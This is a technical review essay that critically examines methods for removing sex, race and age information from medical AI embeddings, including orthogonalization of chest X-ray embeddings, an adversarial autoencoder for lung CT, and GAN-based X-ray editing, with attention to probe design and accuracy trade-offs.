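After debiasing, the notes-only model was 15% worse at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived. With the measurements added, the loss was 4%. Debiasing improved predictions for the 25 conditions, which is hard to explain if all it did was remove information. The rescaling may have helped, since it changed every word's vector, including those of words unrelated to gender or race. Chen and colleagues report no result for rescaling alone.

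They showed the fairness results and the accuracy lost to the threshold correction only in graphs. The correction generally narrowed the gaps in error rates more than the debiased words did, but it lowered AUC, and they called the drop major for predicting death across insurance groups. Some of that drop probably comes from the measure, because AUC depends on ranking patients and they applied the correction to yes-or-no decisions, which can't rank two patients who both received a "yes". The loss in AUC and the gain in fairness were both smaller when they used the model's probabilities.

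Debiasing the words worked best for detecting disorders of lipid metabolism, such as high cholesterol, where it raised AUC and narrowed the racial gaps in both error rates. It worked less well for predicting death across insurance groups, where the gap widened slightly among patients who died and narrowed among survivors. Chen and colleagues did not train a probe, so it is unknown how much gender or race information their edit removed.

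### The case for keeping gender

Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024), in *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*, argue that gender should stay in medical embeddings because it helps predict clinical outcomes. They attribute the bias to gaps in medical research on women. Clinical trials excluded women for decades, partly because researchers worried that the menstrual cycle would affect results, and women suffer more adverse drug reactions as a consequence. In 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration required trials to include women, and their representation has improved since.

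Agmon and colleagues trained TeDi-BERT, a very small BERT, on summaries of clinical trials published in 2010–2013 and 2016–2018. They trained an adversary to predict from the embeddings whether a summary is old or new, and trained BERT to make the two periods hard to tell apart. This was meant to bring the representation of older findings closer to that of newer ones, which rest on better evidence about women. Training only on recent trials would have been simpler but would have left much less text.

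BERT could fool this adversary by giving every summary the same embedding. To prevent that, Agmon and colleagues also penalised distance from the embeddings of a reference model trained without an adversary. With the weights they chose, BERT minimises

0.4 × hidden-word loss − 0.3 × adversary's loss + 0.3 × distance from the reference model

They tested the frozen embeddings on two prediction tasks using MIMIC-III patients. The first was to predict the length of a hospital stay in days, scored by the average size of the error. The second was to predict whether a patient would die or return to intensive care within 30 days of leaving it.

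| Measure | Women, ordinary training | Women, TeDi-BERT | Men, ordinary training | Men, TeDi-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-of-stay error, in days (lower is better) | 4.62 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.54 |
| AUC for return or death (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

TeDi-BERT's improvements were statistically significant but small. The average error in predicted length of stay fell by 0.06 days, or about an hour and a half, and was still four and a half days. Women and men gained equally to two decimal places, so the gender gap stayed at 0.02 on both measures. Agmon and colleagues did find especially large gains in length-of-stay prediction for women from ethnic minorities.

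Another experiment removed gender information from the embeddings directly, using iterative nullspace projection. This method trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at sorting disease and drug names into "feminine" and "masculine" fell from 0.93 to 0.37, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Both clinical predictions got worse. For length of stay, the edited embeddings did worse than those of a BERT with no medical training.

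This result is weaker support for keeping gender than Agmon and colleagues took it to be. The 35 rounds could remove more than a quarter of their embeddings' 128 dimensions, and removing 35 random directions might also have done damage. The method erased gender associations from the names of diseases and drugs, but the clinical models still received demographic details about each patient separately. If those details included gender, as seems likely, the models never lost patient gender, which is the predictor the argument is about.

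### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether to remove this information. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) argues that safety training hides the biases of medical language models without eliminating them, and that debiasing their representations should take priority. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) reject complete removal for much the same reason as Zhang and colleagues. They want to stop a model from using race where it is irrelevant, but not elsewhere.

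Ahsan and Wallace used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can try to interpret. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found a feature that responded to mentions of Black patients and also to cocaine use and incarceration. When they asked one model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. Switching the feature off lowered this to 46%. But when the models judged real hospital summaries or decided whether a patient needed pain relief, switching off all the identified race features shifted their preference between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better in four of five tests.

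Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be mixed up with clinical concepts in realistic tasks, so removing one would damage the other. Gender may be easier to isolate. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that gender information was concentrated in the middle layers of the language models they studied, where they could change it reliably, while race information was more spread out.

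*Vectors Are Not Neutral*, the closest successor to the 2020 experiment, applies the same reversed gradient to Llama 3.1, a much larger model, during training to write hospital summaries. The adversary targeted the vector at the end of the input. On a test with five equally common racial groups, where guessing scores 0.20, a linear probe on this vector scored only 0.230 after ordinary training, so there was little racial information to remove. Debiasing lowered the score to 0.203. A probe on the average of all the input's vectors scored about 0.32 both for the original model and after this debiasing. Training the adversary on that average instead lowered the score only to 0.308. The results for gender followed the same pattern.

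In runs of equal length, raising the debiasing strength λ from 0.02 to 0.5 left the probe's score at about 0.23 but halved the overlap between the model's summaries and those written by doctors. Longer training could also undo the debiasing. At λ = 0.02, a neural probe scored 0.206 after 1,200 steps and 0.228 after 2,000.

Other researchers try to reduce the harm to the main task or avoid removal altogether. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes a linear erasure method that preserves information the task needs, even when it correlates with the attribute. In *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025), Hooman, Wu and colleagues keep the protected attributes and combine separate embeddings of demographics, structured records and notes, giving more weight to sources that produce more equal error rates across groups.

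Methods that also target nonlinear probes have improved outside medicine. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests one on predicting people's professions from short biographies without revealing their gender. With GPT-2 embeddings, the method cut gender-prediction accuracy to about 58% and kept profession accuracy at about 70%. Obliviator, an earlier method, kept profession accuracy at 56% to 65% for the same gender-prediction accuracy. The reported tests do not include clinical notes.

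## Chest X-ray embeddings with age, sex and race projected out

Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary to hide gender, but it worked badly. Linear algebra can do part of the same job exactly, without an adversary. In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) subtracted from chest X-ray embeddings everything that a linear model could predict from a patient's age, sex and race. Linear probes then did no better than chance at predicting sex and race, and average clinical AUC changed by less than 0.015 in either direction. The result is weaker than it looks because the method defeats linear probes by construction and the correction used the test patients' own attributes.

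### Subtracting what the attributes predict

Suppose E is a table of embeddings with one row per patient, and X is a table of the same patients' ages, sexes and races. Linear regression predicts each column of E from X. The correction, which Weber and colleagues call orthogonalization, keeps only what the regression fails to predict:

corrected E = E − X(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀE

The regression weights are (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀE, and multiplying them by X gives the predicted embeddings. Weber and colleagues write the formula as (I − Q₁Q₁ᵀ)E, which gives the same result and is easier to compute.

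If sex is the only attribute and the regression includes a constant, the predicted embedding is simply the average for the patient's sex. This invented example has four patients and embeddings of two numbers:

| Patient | Embedding | Average for that sex | Corrected embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, healthy | (5, 1) | (6, 2) | (−1, −1) |
| Woman, sick | (7, 3) | (6, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Man, healthy | (1, 2) | (2, 3) | (−1, −1) |
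| Man, sick | (3, 4) | (2, 3) | (1, 1) |

The sick woman and the sick man now have identical embeddings, so no probe can tell them apart, but the disease is still easy to detect. This works perfectly only because the men's and women's values differed just in their averages. If the women's values had also varied more than the men's, that difference would have remained after the subtraction, and a nonlinear probe could have used it to predict sex.

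The disease was also equally common in both sexes. If both women had been sick and had the embedding (7, 3), and both men had been healthy and had (1, 2), the correction would have turned every embedding into (0, 0), removing the information about the disease as well as the information about sex.

The projection Sharma used removes a fixed direction from every embedding, so it works on a new patient whose age and sex are unknown. Orthogonalization requires the patient's attributes because the amount it subtracts depends on them.

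### Three models and two datasets

Weber and colleagues tested embeddings from three kinds of model:

- The CXR Foundation Model, from Google, learned from more than 800,000 labelled X-rays from India and the United States. It returns 1,376 numbers per scan.
- CheSS learned from 4.8 million South Korean X-rays without using diagnosis labels. It returns 2,048 numbers.
- The CheXNet classifiers learned to recognise chest findings directly, one from each of the study's two datasets. Their last layer gives 1,024 numbers.

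Both datasets, MIMIC and CheXpert, come from US hospitals. The MIMIC chest X-rays are a separate collection from the MIMIC-III notes. The MIMIC test set had 3,041 scans from only 257 patients, of whom 45 were Black and seven were Asian. The CheXpert test set had 38,240 scans from 12,866 patients. Weber and colleagues used published MIMIC embeddings for Google's model, so they did not test it on CheXpert.

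For each of 14 labels, Weber and colleagues trained one logistic regression, a linear model, on the original embeddings and another on the corrected ones. Twelve labels were abnormalities such as pneumonia. The other two were the presence of a medical device and "No Finding", for a scan with nothing wrong. They trained every model for ten epochs with the same settings and repeated the training from ten random starting points.

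### Recovery fell to chance

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* had already looked for differences by sex and race in the features of a chest X-ray foundation model. To measure how much age, sex and race together affected the predictions, Weber and colleagues regressed the clinical models' scores on all three. With the CXR Foundation Model, the predicted odds of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) rose by about half with ten more years of age and were half as high for Black patients as for White patients.

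After the correction, all these effects were exactly zero. The algebra guarantees that for any dataset, so it shows only that the correction was applied properly. The probes and the clinical AUCs are more informative:

| Embedding and dataset | AUC for sex | AUC for identifying Black patients | Average error in predicted age, years | Average clinical AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXR Foundation Model, MIMIC | 0.979 → 0.507 | 0.871 → 0.509 | 8.0 → 11.0 | 0.789 → 0.778 |
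| CheSS, MIMIC | 0.945 → 0.482 | 0.768 → 0.478 | 7.9 → 9.9 | 0.695 → 0.696 |
| CheXNet, MIMIC | 0.832 → 0.456 | 0.652 → 0.498 | 8.8 → 9.9 | 0.679 → 0.678 |
| CheSS, CheXpert | 0.946 → 0.499 | 0.762 → 0.498 | 9.3 → 13.9 | 0.710 → 0.723 |
| CheXNet, CheXpert | 0.868 → 0.496 | 0.688 → 0.497 | 10.7 → 13.9 | 0.720 → 0.721 |

For the CXR Foundation Model, the correction reduced sex recovery by 98.5% and clinical discrimination by 3.8%. The age probes' errors were about as large as those from guessing the average age for every patient, or slightly larger. With CheSS on CheXpert, the sex probe predicted the same sex for every scan, and the race probe predicted White for every patient.

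In percentage terms, average clinical AUC fell by 1.39% for the CXR Foundation Model and rose by 1.83% for CheSS on CheXpert. Weber and colleagues report a fall of 0.14% for CheSS on MIMIC, but their own AUCs show a rise of about that size.

### The findings that lost and gained most

The AUC for "No Finding" fell the most. With the CXR Foundation Model, it dropped from 0.801 to 0.770, losing about 10% of its margin above chance (0.5). It also fell in the other four comparisons. A supplementary table gives 0.786 as the corrected figure, which would halve the loss.

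Age probably explains much of the loss in accuracy. Older patients are less likely to have a clear scan, and in the original model, ten more years of age lowered the predicted odds of a clear scan by 29%. In Sharma's matching test on another chest X-ray dataset, removing age and sex lowered AUC by 0.013 to 0.026 for detecting effusion and an enlarged heart, but barely changed it among matched patients.

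With CheSS on CheXpert, 11 of the 14 labels improved, which is odd because the method only removes information. Pneumonia improved the most, from 0.610 to 0.652.

The short training may explain the gain. Weber and colleagues did not tune the settings because they were studying the influence of protected attributes, not trying to maximise accuracy. Ten epochs gave the clinical models about 3,000 weight updates on CheXpert, compared with about 7,000 on MIMIC. Models trained this way tend to learn the strongest patterns first, and age and sex are strong patterns in these embeddings. Removing them may have let the models learn the signs of disease sooner. If so, longer training on the original embeddings would shrink the gain.

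The gains could also be real, because the correction uses each patient's recorded age, which the original clinical model never received. Adjusting for what is normal at a given age can make disease easier to detect, and that advantage would persist with longer training. Weber and colleagues did not test longer training, so the gains are weak evidence that the correction improves diagnosis.

The classifier also missed many more diagnoses, although AUC changed little. With the CXR Foundation Model, the share of effusions it caught fell from 61% to 49%, and the share of enlarged hearts fell from 35% to 17%, while false alarms became rarer. AUC barely changes when all the scores drop together, even if fewer of them reach the threshold.

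This happened on MIMIC but hardly at all on CheXpert. One possible reason is that Weber and colleagues corrected the training and test sets separately, which removes most of the difference in average scores between them. MIMIC's test patients were three years older on average than its training patients and may have been sicker, while the two CheXpert groups were almost the same age. Choosing a new threshold might restore most of the lost detections, but a hospital that kept the old one would miss many more effusions.

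### The gaps between groups

Weber and colleagues also compared the AUC in each age, sex and race group with the overall AUC, for effusion and enlarged hearts. Most of the gaps narrowed. With CheSS on MIMIC, for example, one group's AUC for effusion went from 12.5% below the overall AUC to 7.8% below. Other gaps remained, which they took as a sign that the attributes relate to the diagnoses in ways too complex for a linear model to capture.

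The MIMIC gaps are uncertain because the groups were small. Seven patients are too few to show how well a model works for Asian patients, even if they contributed 130 scans. AUC gaps also don't show whether the underdiagnosis gap changed.

### Why the probes had to fail

After orthogonalization, any weighted sum of the corrected numbers is uncorrelated with age, sex and race among the patients used for the correction. Weber and colleagues corrected the test set with the test patients' own attributes, so this also held for the scans on which they scored the probes. A linear probe's average score therefore had to be the same for men and women. Its AUC for predicting sex could still differ a little from 0.5 if men's and women's scores were distributed differently around that average, but it could hardly have been high.

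The fall from 0.979 to 0.507 is therefore weak evidence of what a better probe could find. A small neural network could still recover sex after Kim and colleagues' similar subtraction, and Askari and Golnari trained one that scored 0.994 for sex after LEACE. The correction stopped only linear probes from recovering the attributes, although Weber and colleagues had concluded that nobody could recover them. In the abstract of the later conference version, *Preventing Sensitive Information Leakage via Post-Hoc Orthogonalization* (2025), Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues claim only that the correction removes the attributes' harmful effects on predictions.

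That claim holds for a clinical model's raw scores but not for the probabilities computed from them. Suppose three women have raw scores of −1, −1 and 2, and three men all score 0. Both groups average 0, but when the logistic function converts each score to a probability, the women average 0.47 and the men 0.50. A threshold of 1 on the raw scores would flag one woman and no men.

Weber worked on a follow-up that measured this effect. Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities*, used MIMIC embeddings to predict effusion and tested whether the attributes still influenced the predicted probabilities:

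| Attribute | Effect with no correction | After orthogonalization | After the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.237 | 0.453 | −0.011 |
| Black | −0.483 | −0.117 | −0.001 |
| Male | 0.064 | 0.014 | 0.001 |

About a fifth of the age effect and a quarter of the effect of being Black remained after orthogonalization, and both remaining effects were statistically significant. The new method fits the clinical model so that its probabilities are uncorrelated with the attributes. In this test it raised AUC by 0.02. Rügamer and colleagues caution that uncorrelated probabilities could still depend on the attributes.

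### When subtraction adds information

Subtracting an amount that depends on a patient's attributes can also leave information about those attributes in the result. Suppose a measurement takes only whole numbers and averages 3.2 in one group and 3.7 in another. Subtracting the averages turns a 4 into 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, so the group can now be identified from the decimals. A decision tree can use this pattern even though a linear model can't.

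Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, used an extreme test to show how strong the effect can be. They subtracted the outcome that the models had to predict. On ten standard datasets, logistic regression got worse, as expected, but random forests and small neural networks each improved on seven.

To check that the improvement came from the subtraction, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled the measurements in a bank's customer data, which destroyed any real relationship with the outcome. A decision tree scored 0.48 on the shuffled data before the subtraction and 0.99 after. When they subtracted weaker, simulated variables, they saw signs of leakage in five of the ten datasets.

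Weber and colleagues used only linear models, so this kind of leakage probably doesn't explain their gains in clinical accuracy. It matters more when corrected embeddings are shared, because recipients can train any model on them. A 2026 study by He and colleagues found that orthogonalization could raise conditional recovery above its level in the original embeddings.

### Correcting a new patient's scan

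Orthogonalization also needs the age, sex and race of every new patient. Race in particular may be missing from a record or recorded differently at another hospital.

The published version also needs a group of patients. A regression fitted to a single patient predicts that patient's embedding perfectly, so subtracting the prediction leaves only zeros. Weber and colleagues write that the method works by construction even for one patient, but in that case it would delete the clinical information too. They warn that estimates from small groups are unreliable and suggest at least ten patients per attribute, or more cautiously twenty.

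A hospital could avoid this problem by fitting the regression once on its training patients and reusing the weights, as Hamdan and colleagues did in their tests. This method can be applied to a single patient, but it still requires that patient's attributes and no longer guarantees zero correlation among new patients.

When attributes are missing, Weber and colleagues suggest correcting the clinical model instead of the embedding. Developers need the attributes only for the training patients, and the corrected model can make predictions for new patients from their scans alone. But this leaves the embedding unchanged, so anyone who has it can still train a probe to recover the patient's sex or race.

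Weber and colleagues argue that when an attribute is medically useful, a clinical model should receive it as a separate input alongside the corrected embedding. A doctor could then see how much the patient's age or sex affected the prediction, which is hard when that information is spread across more than a thousand numbers. This could also recover accuracy lost by removing age, for example on "No Finding", but the model would be using the attribute again.

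## Lung CT embeddings passed through an adversarial autoencoder

Unlike orthogonalization, a network can be designed to need patients' attributes only during training. In *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025), Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues built such a network for lung CT embeddings. It lowered the AUC for predicting sex from 0.999 to 0.669. Accuracy at predicting lung cancer stayed exactly the same, but cancer was so rare in these patients that accuracy could hardly have changed. The AUCs for predicting cancer suggest that the network did discard useful clinical information.

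### Compressing an embedding and rebuilding it

The embeddings came from CT Foundation, a Google model that turns a three-dimensional CT scan into 1,408 numbers. Google trained it on more than half a million scans paired with radiologists' reports (Kiraly and Traverse, 2024, *Taking medical imaging embeddings 3D*). Outside researchers can't retrain the model, so Zheng and colleagues added a second network to process its embeddings. They wanted this network to hide several attributes at once and not need rebuilding for each clinical task.

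The network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input from a compressed version. Its encoder reduces the embedding's 1,408 numbers to 500, and its decoder rebuilds 1,408 numbers from those. The encoder and decoder are each a single linear layer.

In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives a mean μ and a variance σ² for each position in the narrow layer. The value passed to the decoder is

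z = μ + σε

where ε is random noise drawn from a standard bell curve. Training also adds a penalty, called the KL divergence, for each position:

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The penalty is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every patient, in which case the position contains only noise. Any position that carries information about patients adds to the penalty, so training keeps the information most useful for rebuilding the embedding and obscures the rest with noise.

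The adversary reads the narrow layer. One branch predicts sex and the other predicts age. The autoencoder should therefore minimise

reconstruction error + KL penalty − λ × (adversary's sex loss + adversary's age loss)

Zheng and colleagues write that the encoder minimises the adversary's loss, but minimising it would make sex and age easier to predict, so the wording is probably a mistake. They give no value for λ and don't vary it. Sarullo and Swamidass (2024), in *Understanding and mitigating the impact of race with adversarial autoencoders*, had already used the same type of network to reduce the influence of race.

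Zheng and colleagues did vary the width of the narrow layer, from 10 numbers to 700. A narrower layer removes more information about sex because it lets less information through overall, but this also leaves less room for signs of cancer.

### The screening trial and its patients

The scans came from the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), which tested whether CT screening reduces deaths from lung cancer. According to *Early Detection of Lung Cancer in the NLST Dataset*, the trial enrolled more than 53,000 people aged 55 to 74 between 2002 and 2004 and offered about half of them a low-dose CT scan once a year for three years. Participants had to have a smoking history of at least 30 pack-years, the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years, according to *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*.

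Zheng and colleagues trained the network on 52,696 images from 10,299 patients and tested it on 11,421 images from 2,199 others. In the test set, 60% of the images came from men and 94% came from White patients. The network targeted only sex and age, so the study did not test whether it could hide race.

The division of patients came with CT Foundation. In *Health AI Developer Foundations*, Kiraly, Baur and colleagues (2024) trace it to the training and tuning groups of an earlier Google study, Ardila, Kiraly and colleagues' *End-to-end lung cancer screening with three-dimensional deep learning*. The debiasing experiment was therefore tested on the earlier study's tuning group. Zheng and colleagues' scores for width 500 on the "tune split" are identical to their headline results, so they also used this group to choose the width. They had no other patients on whom to check that choice.

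### Why the cancer accuracy could not fall

The accuracy of predicting cancer within one year was 0.986 with both the original and the debiased embeddings. For cancer within two years, it was 0.977 with both.

Zheng and colleagues don't give the share of test images with cancer, but earlier work on the same trial allows a close estimate. In *Improving the specificity of lung cancer screening CT using deep learning*, Ardila, Choi and colleagues (2018) analysed 42,943 NLST scans from 14,863 patients, 620 of whom developed cancer. They counted a scan as positive if doctors confirmed cancer in the same screening year. If each of the 620 patients contributed one positive scan, 1.4% of the scans were positive, and a model that always predicted "no cancer" would have an accuracy of 0.986. The same model would have an accuracy of 0.987 on that study's test group, which had 86 cancers in 6,716 cases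 according to Nishino (2020) in *Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer*.

A model that labeled every scan cancer-free would probably have matched the reported accuracy to within about 0.001. If 14 of 1,000 scans showed cancer, it would be right about the other 986 and miss all 14. Its AUC would be 0.5, because it gives patients with and without cancer the same score. Accuracy is misleading in this way for any rare disease, and here it can't show whether debiasing made cancer detection worse.

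### How much sex and age information remained

At width 500, debiasing reduced the probe's recovery of sex by 66%, to an AUC of 0.669. The probe still ranked about 67 of every 100 male–female pairs correctly, so the network had not eliminated the information, although Zheng and colleagues claimed it had. The result looks better when measured by accuracy, which fell from 0.994 to 0.647, close to the 0.596 that always answering "male" would have scored.

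After debiasing, a linear probe's average error in predicting age rose from 2.73 to 4.17 years. Ages in this group had a standard deviation of 5.1 years, so guessing the average age for everyone would give an error of a little over four years. The probe could therefore recover very little about age from the debiased embeddings.

Zheng and colleagues used only linear probes, reasoning that they detect demographic information with little risk of overfitting. A year earlier, Zheng, Jacobs and Parekh (2024), in *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings*, had also tried decision trees and random forests on the original embeddings. Testing these models on the debiased embeddings would have been more informative, since nonlinear probes can succeed where linear ones fail, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Google's evaluation of CT Foundation used small neural networks, and a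 similar probe might give a figure much lower than 66%.

### What a narrower layer costs

Zheng and colleagues trained the network at nine widths and reported AUCs for cancer at each one:

| Width | AUC for sex | Error in predicted age, years | AUC for cancer within 1 year | AUC for cancer within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.691 | 4.05 | 0.952 | 0.887 |
| 600 | 0.685 | 4.08 | 0.928 | 0.866 |
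| 500 | 0.669 | 4.17 | 0.897 | 0.856 |
| 400 | 0.669 | 4.27 | 0.873 | 0.810 |
| 300 | 0.644 | 4.18 | 0.853 | 0.793 |
| 200 | 0.615 | 4.25 | 0.809 | 0.739 |
| 100 | 0.581 | 4.30 | 0.732 | 0.671 |
| 50 | 0.561 | 4.26 | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| 10 | 0.524 | 4.28 | 0.572 | 0.536 |

The differences between neighbouring widths show what each further step bought and what it cost:

| Change in width | Fall in AUC for sex | Fall in AUC for cancer within 1 year |
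|---|---|---|
| 700 → 600 | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| 600 → 500 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 500 → 400 | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| 400 → 300 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| 300 → 200 | 0.029 | 0.044 |
| 200 → 100 | 0.034 | 0.077 |
| 100 → 50 | 0.020 | 0.068 |
| 50 → 10 | 0.037 | 0.092 |

Only the step from a width of 400 to 300 lowered the AUC for sex by more than it lowered the AUC for cancer. Over the whole range, the AUC for sex fell by 0.167 and the AUC for cancer by 0.380. A developer who had decided beforehand how much cancer AUC to give up could pick a width from these figures, but every width below 700 reduces the AUC for cancer.

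The differences in AUC from one width to the next are uncertain because the test group contained few cancers. If the cancer rate matched the rest of the trial, roughly 90 of the 2,199 patients had cancer. Ardila and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.942 for their network in a group of similar size, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.910 to 0.969. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two widths could be chance, although testing the same patients at every width makes the comparison somewhat more reliable. The overall decline is far too large and regular to be chance.

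Measured from chance, the two scores shrink almost in step. The table below gives each margin above 0.5 as a percentage of the margin at width 700:

| Width | Sex margin kept | One-year cancer margin kept |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 88% | 88% |
| 300 | 75% | 78% |
| 200 | 60% | 68% |
| 100 | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 32% | 36% |
| 10 | 13% | 16% |

As the layer narrowed, the sex margin shrank only slightly faster than the cancer margin. It would have shrunk much faster if narrowing had selectively removed information about sex. Below 700, a narrower layer seems mostly to discard information of every kind.

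### The original embedding is too easy a baseline

Zheng and colleagues chose width 500 because the cancer models did at least as well at that width as on the original embeddings. They report that debiasing raised the AUC for cancer slightly, so the original embedding must have scored just under 0.897 for one-year cancer. By that comparison, reducing sex recovery by two thirds did not lower the AUC for cancer.

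The AUC of 0.952 at width 700 casts doubt on this. It is well above the original embedding's, although compression can't add information about cancer. Because the encoder and decoder are both linear, a linear model trained on the rebuilt embedding computes a weighted sum of the original 1,408 numbers, with some noise added. Applying the same weighted sum to the original embeddings, without the noise, should give an AUC of about 0.952 or better.

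The linear model that Zheng and colleagues trained on the original embeddings must therefore have been a poor fit. It had 1,408 weights, and the training group probably contained only a little over 400 patients with cancer, so the model could easily have picked up accidental patterns. Compression leaves fewer patterns to pick up. A stronger penalty on large weights might have had the same benefit without removing anything from the embeddings.

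The AUC at width 500 was 0.055 below the reference of 0.952, a loss of 12% of clinical discrimination above chance. The loss could be larger, since the AUC was still rising at width 700, the widest Zheng and colleagues tried. Debiasing at width 700 had already removed 62% of sex recovery, and narrowing to 500 removed only another four percentage points.

### The missing control

It is also unclear how much of the debiasing came from the adversary, because the experiment did not include an autoencoder trained without one. Such an autoencoder would compress the embeddings and add noise in the same way, but it would not be trained to hide sex. If its AUC for sex at width 500 were 0.95, the adversary would account for most of the fall to 0.669, but if it were 0.70, compression would account for nearly all of it.

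The results at width 700 favour the adversary as the explanation for the loss of information about sex. A linear probe could predict sex from the original embedding with an AUC of 0.999, but at width 700 this had fallen to 0.691, while the AUC for cancer was at its highest. Compression alone would have had to discard most of the information about sex and keep the signs of cancer. That is possible, because an autoencoder keeps whatever accounts for the largest differences between embeddings, and a linear probe can reach 0.999 by adding up many small differences. But it would be a coincidence. The adversary probably caused much of the drop in the AUC for sex before width 700, and compression probably caused most of the drop after it.

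Another way to separate the two effects is to keep the width fixed and vary the adversary's strength. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) does this for models that predict age from biological samples and reports how well a linear probe recovers sex and tissue type at each strength.

To check whether erasing age and sex did more damage than erasing something meaningless, Sharma gave each patient the age and sex of another patient chosen at random, then repeated the same erasure. This control would also suit the autoencoder. Training it against an adversary with shuffled labels would keep the layers, noise and training procedure the same, but the labels would have no real relation to the embeddings. If sex were harder to recover after training with the true labels than with the shuffled ones, the difference would come from debiasing.

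### Smaller gaps and poisoned labels

Zheng and colleagues also compared the share of cancers their models identified in each group. For one-year cancer, the difference between men and women fell from 0.035 to 0.014, and the difference between age groups also fell.

These figures are hard to interpret without the detection rates. A model that detects almost no cancers has almost no gap between groups, and the accuracy scores don't rule out that both models detected very few. The number of cancer images is also small. If 1.4% of the test images showed cancer, about 65 of those came from women, and detecting one more would change the women's rate by about 0.015. One or two images could account for the whole improvement in the gap between men and women.

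*Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* reports that Sybil, a model that estimates lung-cancer risk, had an AUC of 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men. Another model, set to clear 90% of healthy patients, detected 69% of cancers in White participants and 39% in Black participants. Zheng and colleagues' test of detection rates for men and women cannot show whether debiasing would narrow either gap.

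They also simulated an attack on the training data by flipping the cancer labels of up to 100% of the men and retraining the models. With the original embeddings, the gap in detection between men and women rose to nearly 1. With the debiased embeddings, it never exceeded 0.046. Flipping the women's labels had a similar effect.

This is good evidence that the debiased embeddings made it harder for a linear model to single out one sex, but it doesn't show that the model still detected cancer, because Zheng and colleagues measured only the gap in this experiment. Flipping every man's label marks about 99% of men as having cancer, and men supplied 59% of the training images. A model that can't tell men from women might therefore flag nearly everybody, which would make the gap close to zero and the test useless.

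### Editing the X-ray before it is embedded

A related method changes the image itself. In *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) rebuilt a network that Hu and colleagues published in 2024. The network redraws a chest X-ray to make the patient's sex or age ambiguous. Feedback from a second network trains it to produce realistic images with the intended attribute, and a reconstruction loss keeps the new image close to the original.

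The debiasing strength, α, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the image should stay the same, at 1 it should look like that of a patient of the opposite sex, and at 0.5 it should be neutral. Solomon and colleagues scored the edited images with a separate network trained to recognise sex, and trained another network on the same images to predict 15 labels, including "No Finding". They used 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients.

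Hu and colleagues' version read the image with a convolutional network, which builds up a picture from small neighbouring areas. Solomon and colleagues retrained that version and compared it with one that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. Without any editing, the average diagnostic AUC was 0.802. These are the results for sex at α = 0.5:

| Version | AUC for sex | Diagnostic AUC after editing |
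|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.997 → 0.832 | 0.776 |
| Convolutional network, retrained | 0.997 → 0.996 | 0.493 |
| Convolutional network, as Hu and colleagues reported it | 1.00 → 0.93 | 0.805 |

With the vision transformer, recovery of sex fell by 33% and clinical discrimination by about 9%. For age, recovery fell by 32% and discrimination by 13%. Solomon and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.80 for sex in their summary, but their detailed results give 0.83 for sex and 0.80 for age.

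The retrained convolutional network removed almost no information about sex, yet diagnosis fell to chance, so the result doesn't show a trade-off between the two. A failed run is a more likely explanation than a weakness of convolutional networks. Solomon and colleagues had to rewrite a missing script for generating the images, and they describe the code as unstable. They also found that this version left the X-rays almost unchanged, so a diagnostic network should still have been able to learn from them. Their two sets of results for this version disagree, with a diagnostic accuracy of 0.235 in one and 0.568 in the other. Hu and colleagues got 0.805 with a convolutional version, so this type of network can preserve diagnosis. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that the choice of architecture determines how much accuracy is lost through debiasing.

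Changing the strength setting, α, also had a much less gradual effect than changing the width of Zheng and colleagues' autoencoder. With the vision transformer, sex was as easy to recognise at α = 0.4 as in the original images, but the AUC was 0.10 or less at α = 0.6 and 0.016 at α = 1. Scores this far below 0.5 mean that the recognition network ranked nearly every pair of one male and one female patient in the wrong order. The images therefore still contained the information about sex, and reversing the network's answers at α = 1 would give an AUC of 0.984.

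This also makes the score of 0.83 at α = 0.5 less certain. A network trained on the edited images, labelled with patients' true sexes, would have learned the swap and scored well above 0.5 at α = 1. The recognition network evidently had not learned it, so a new probe trained on the images edited at α = 0.5 might score higher than 0.83.

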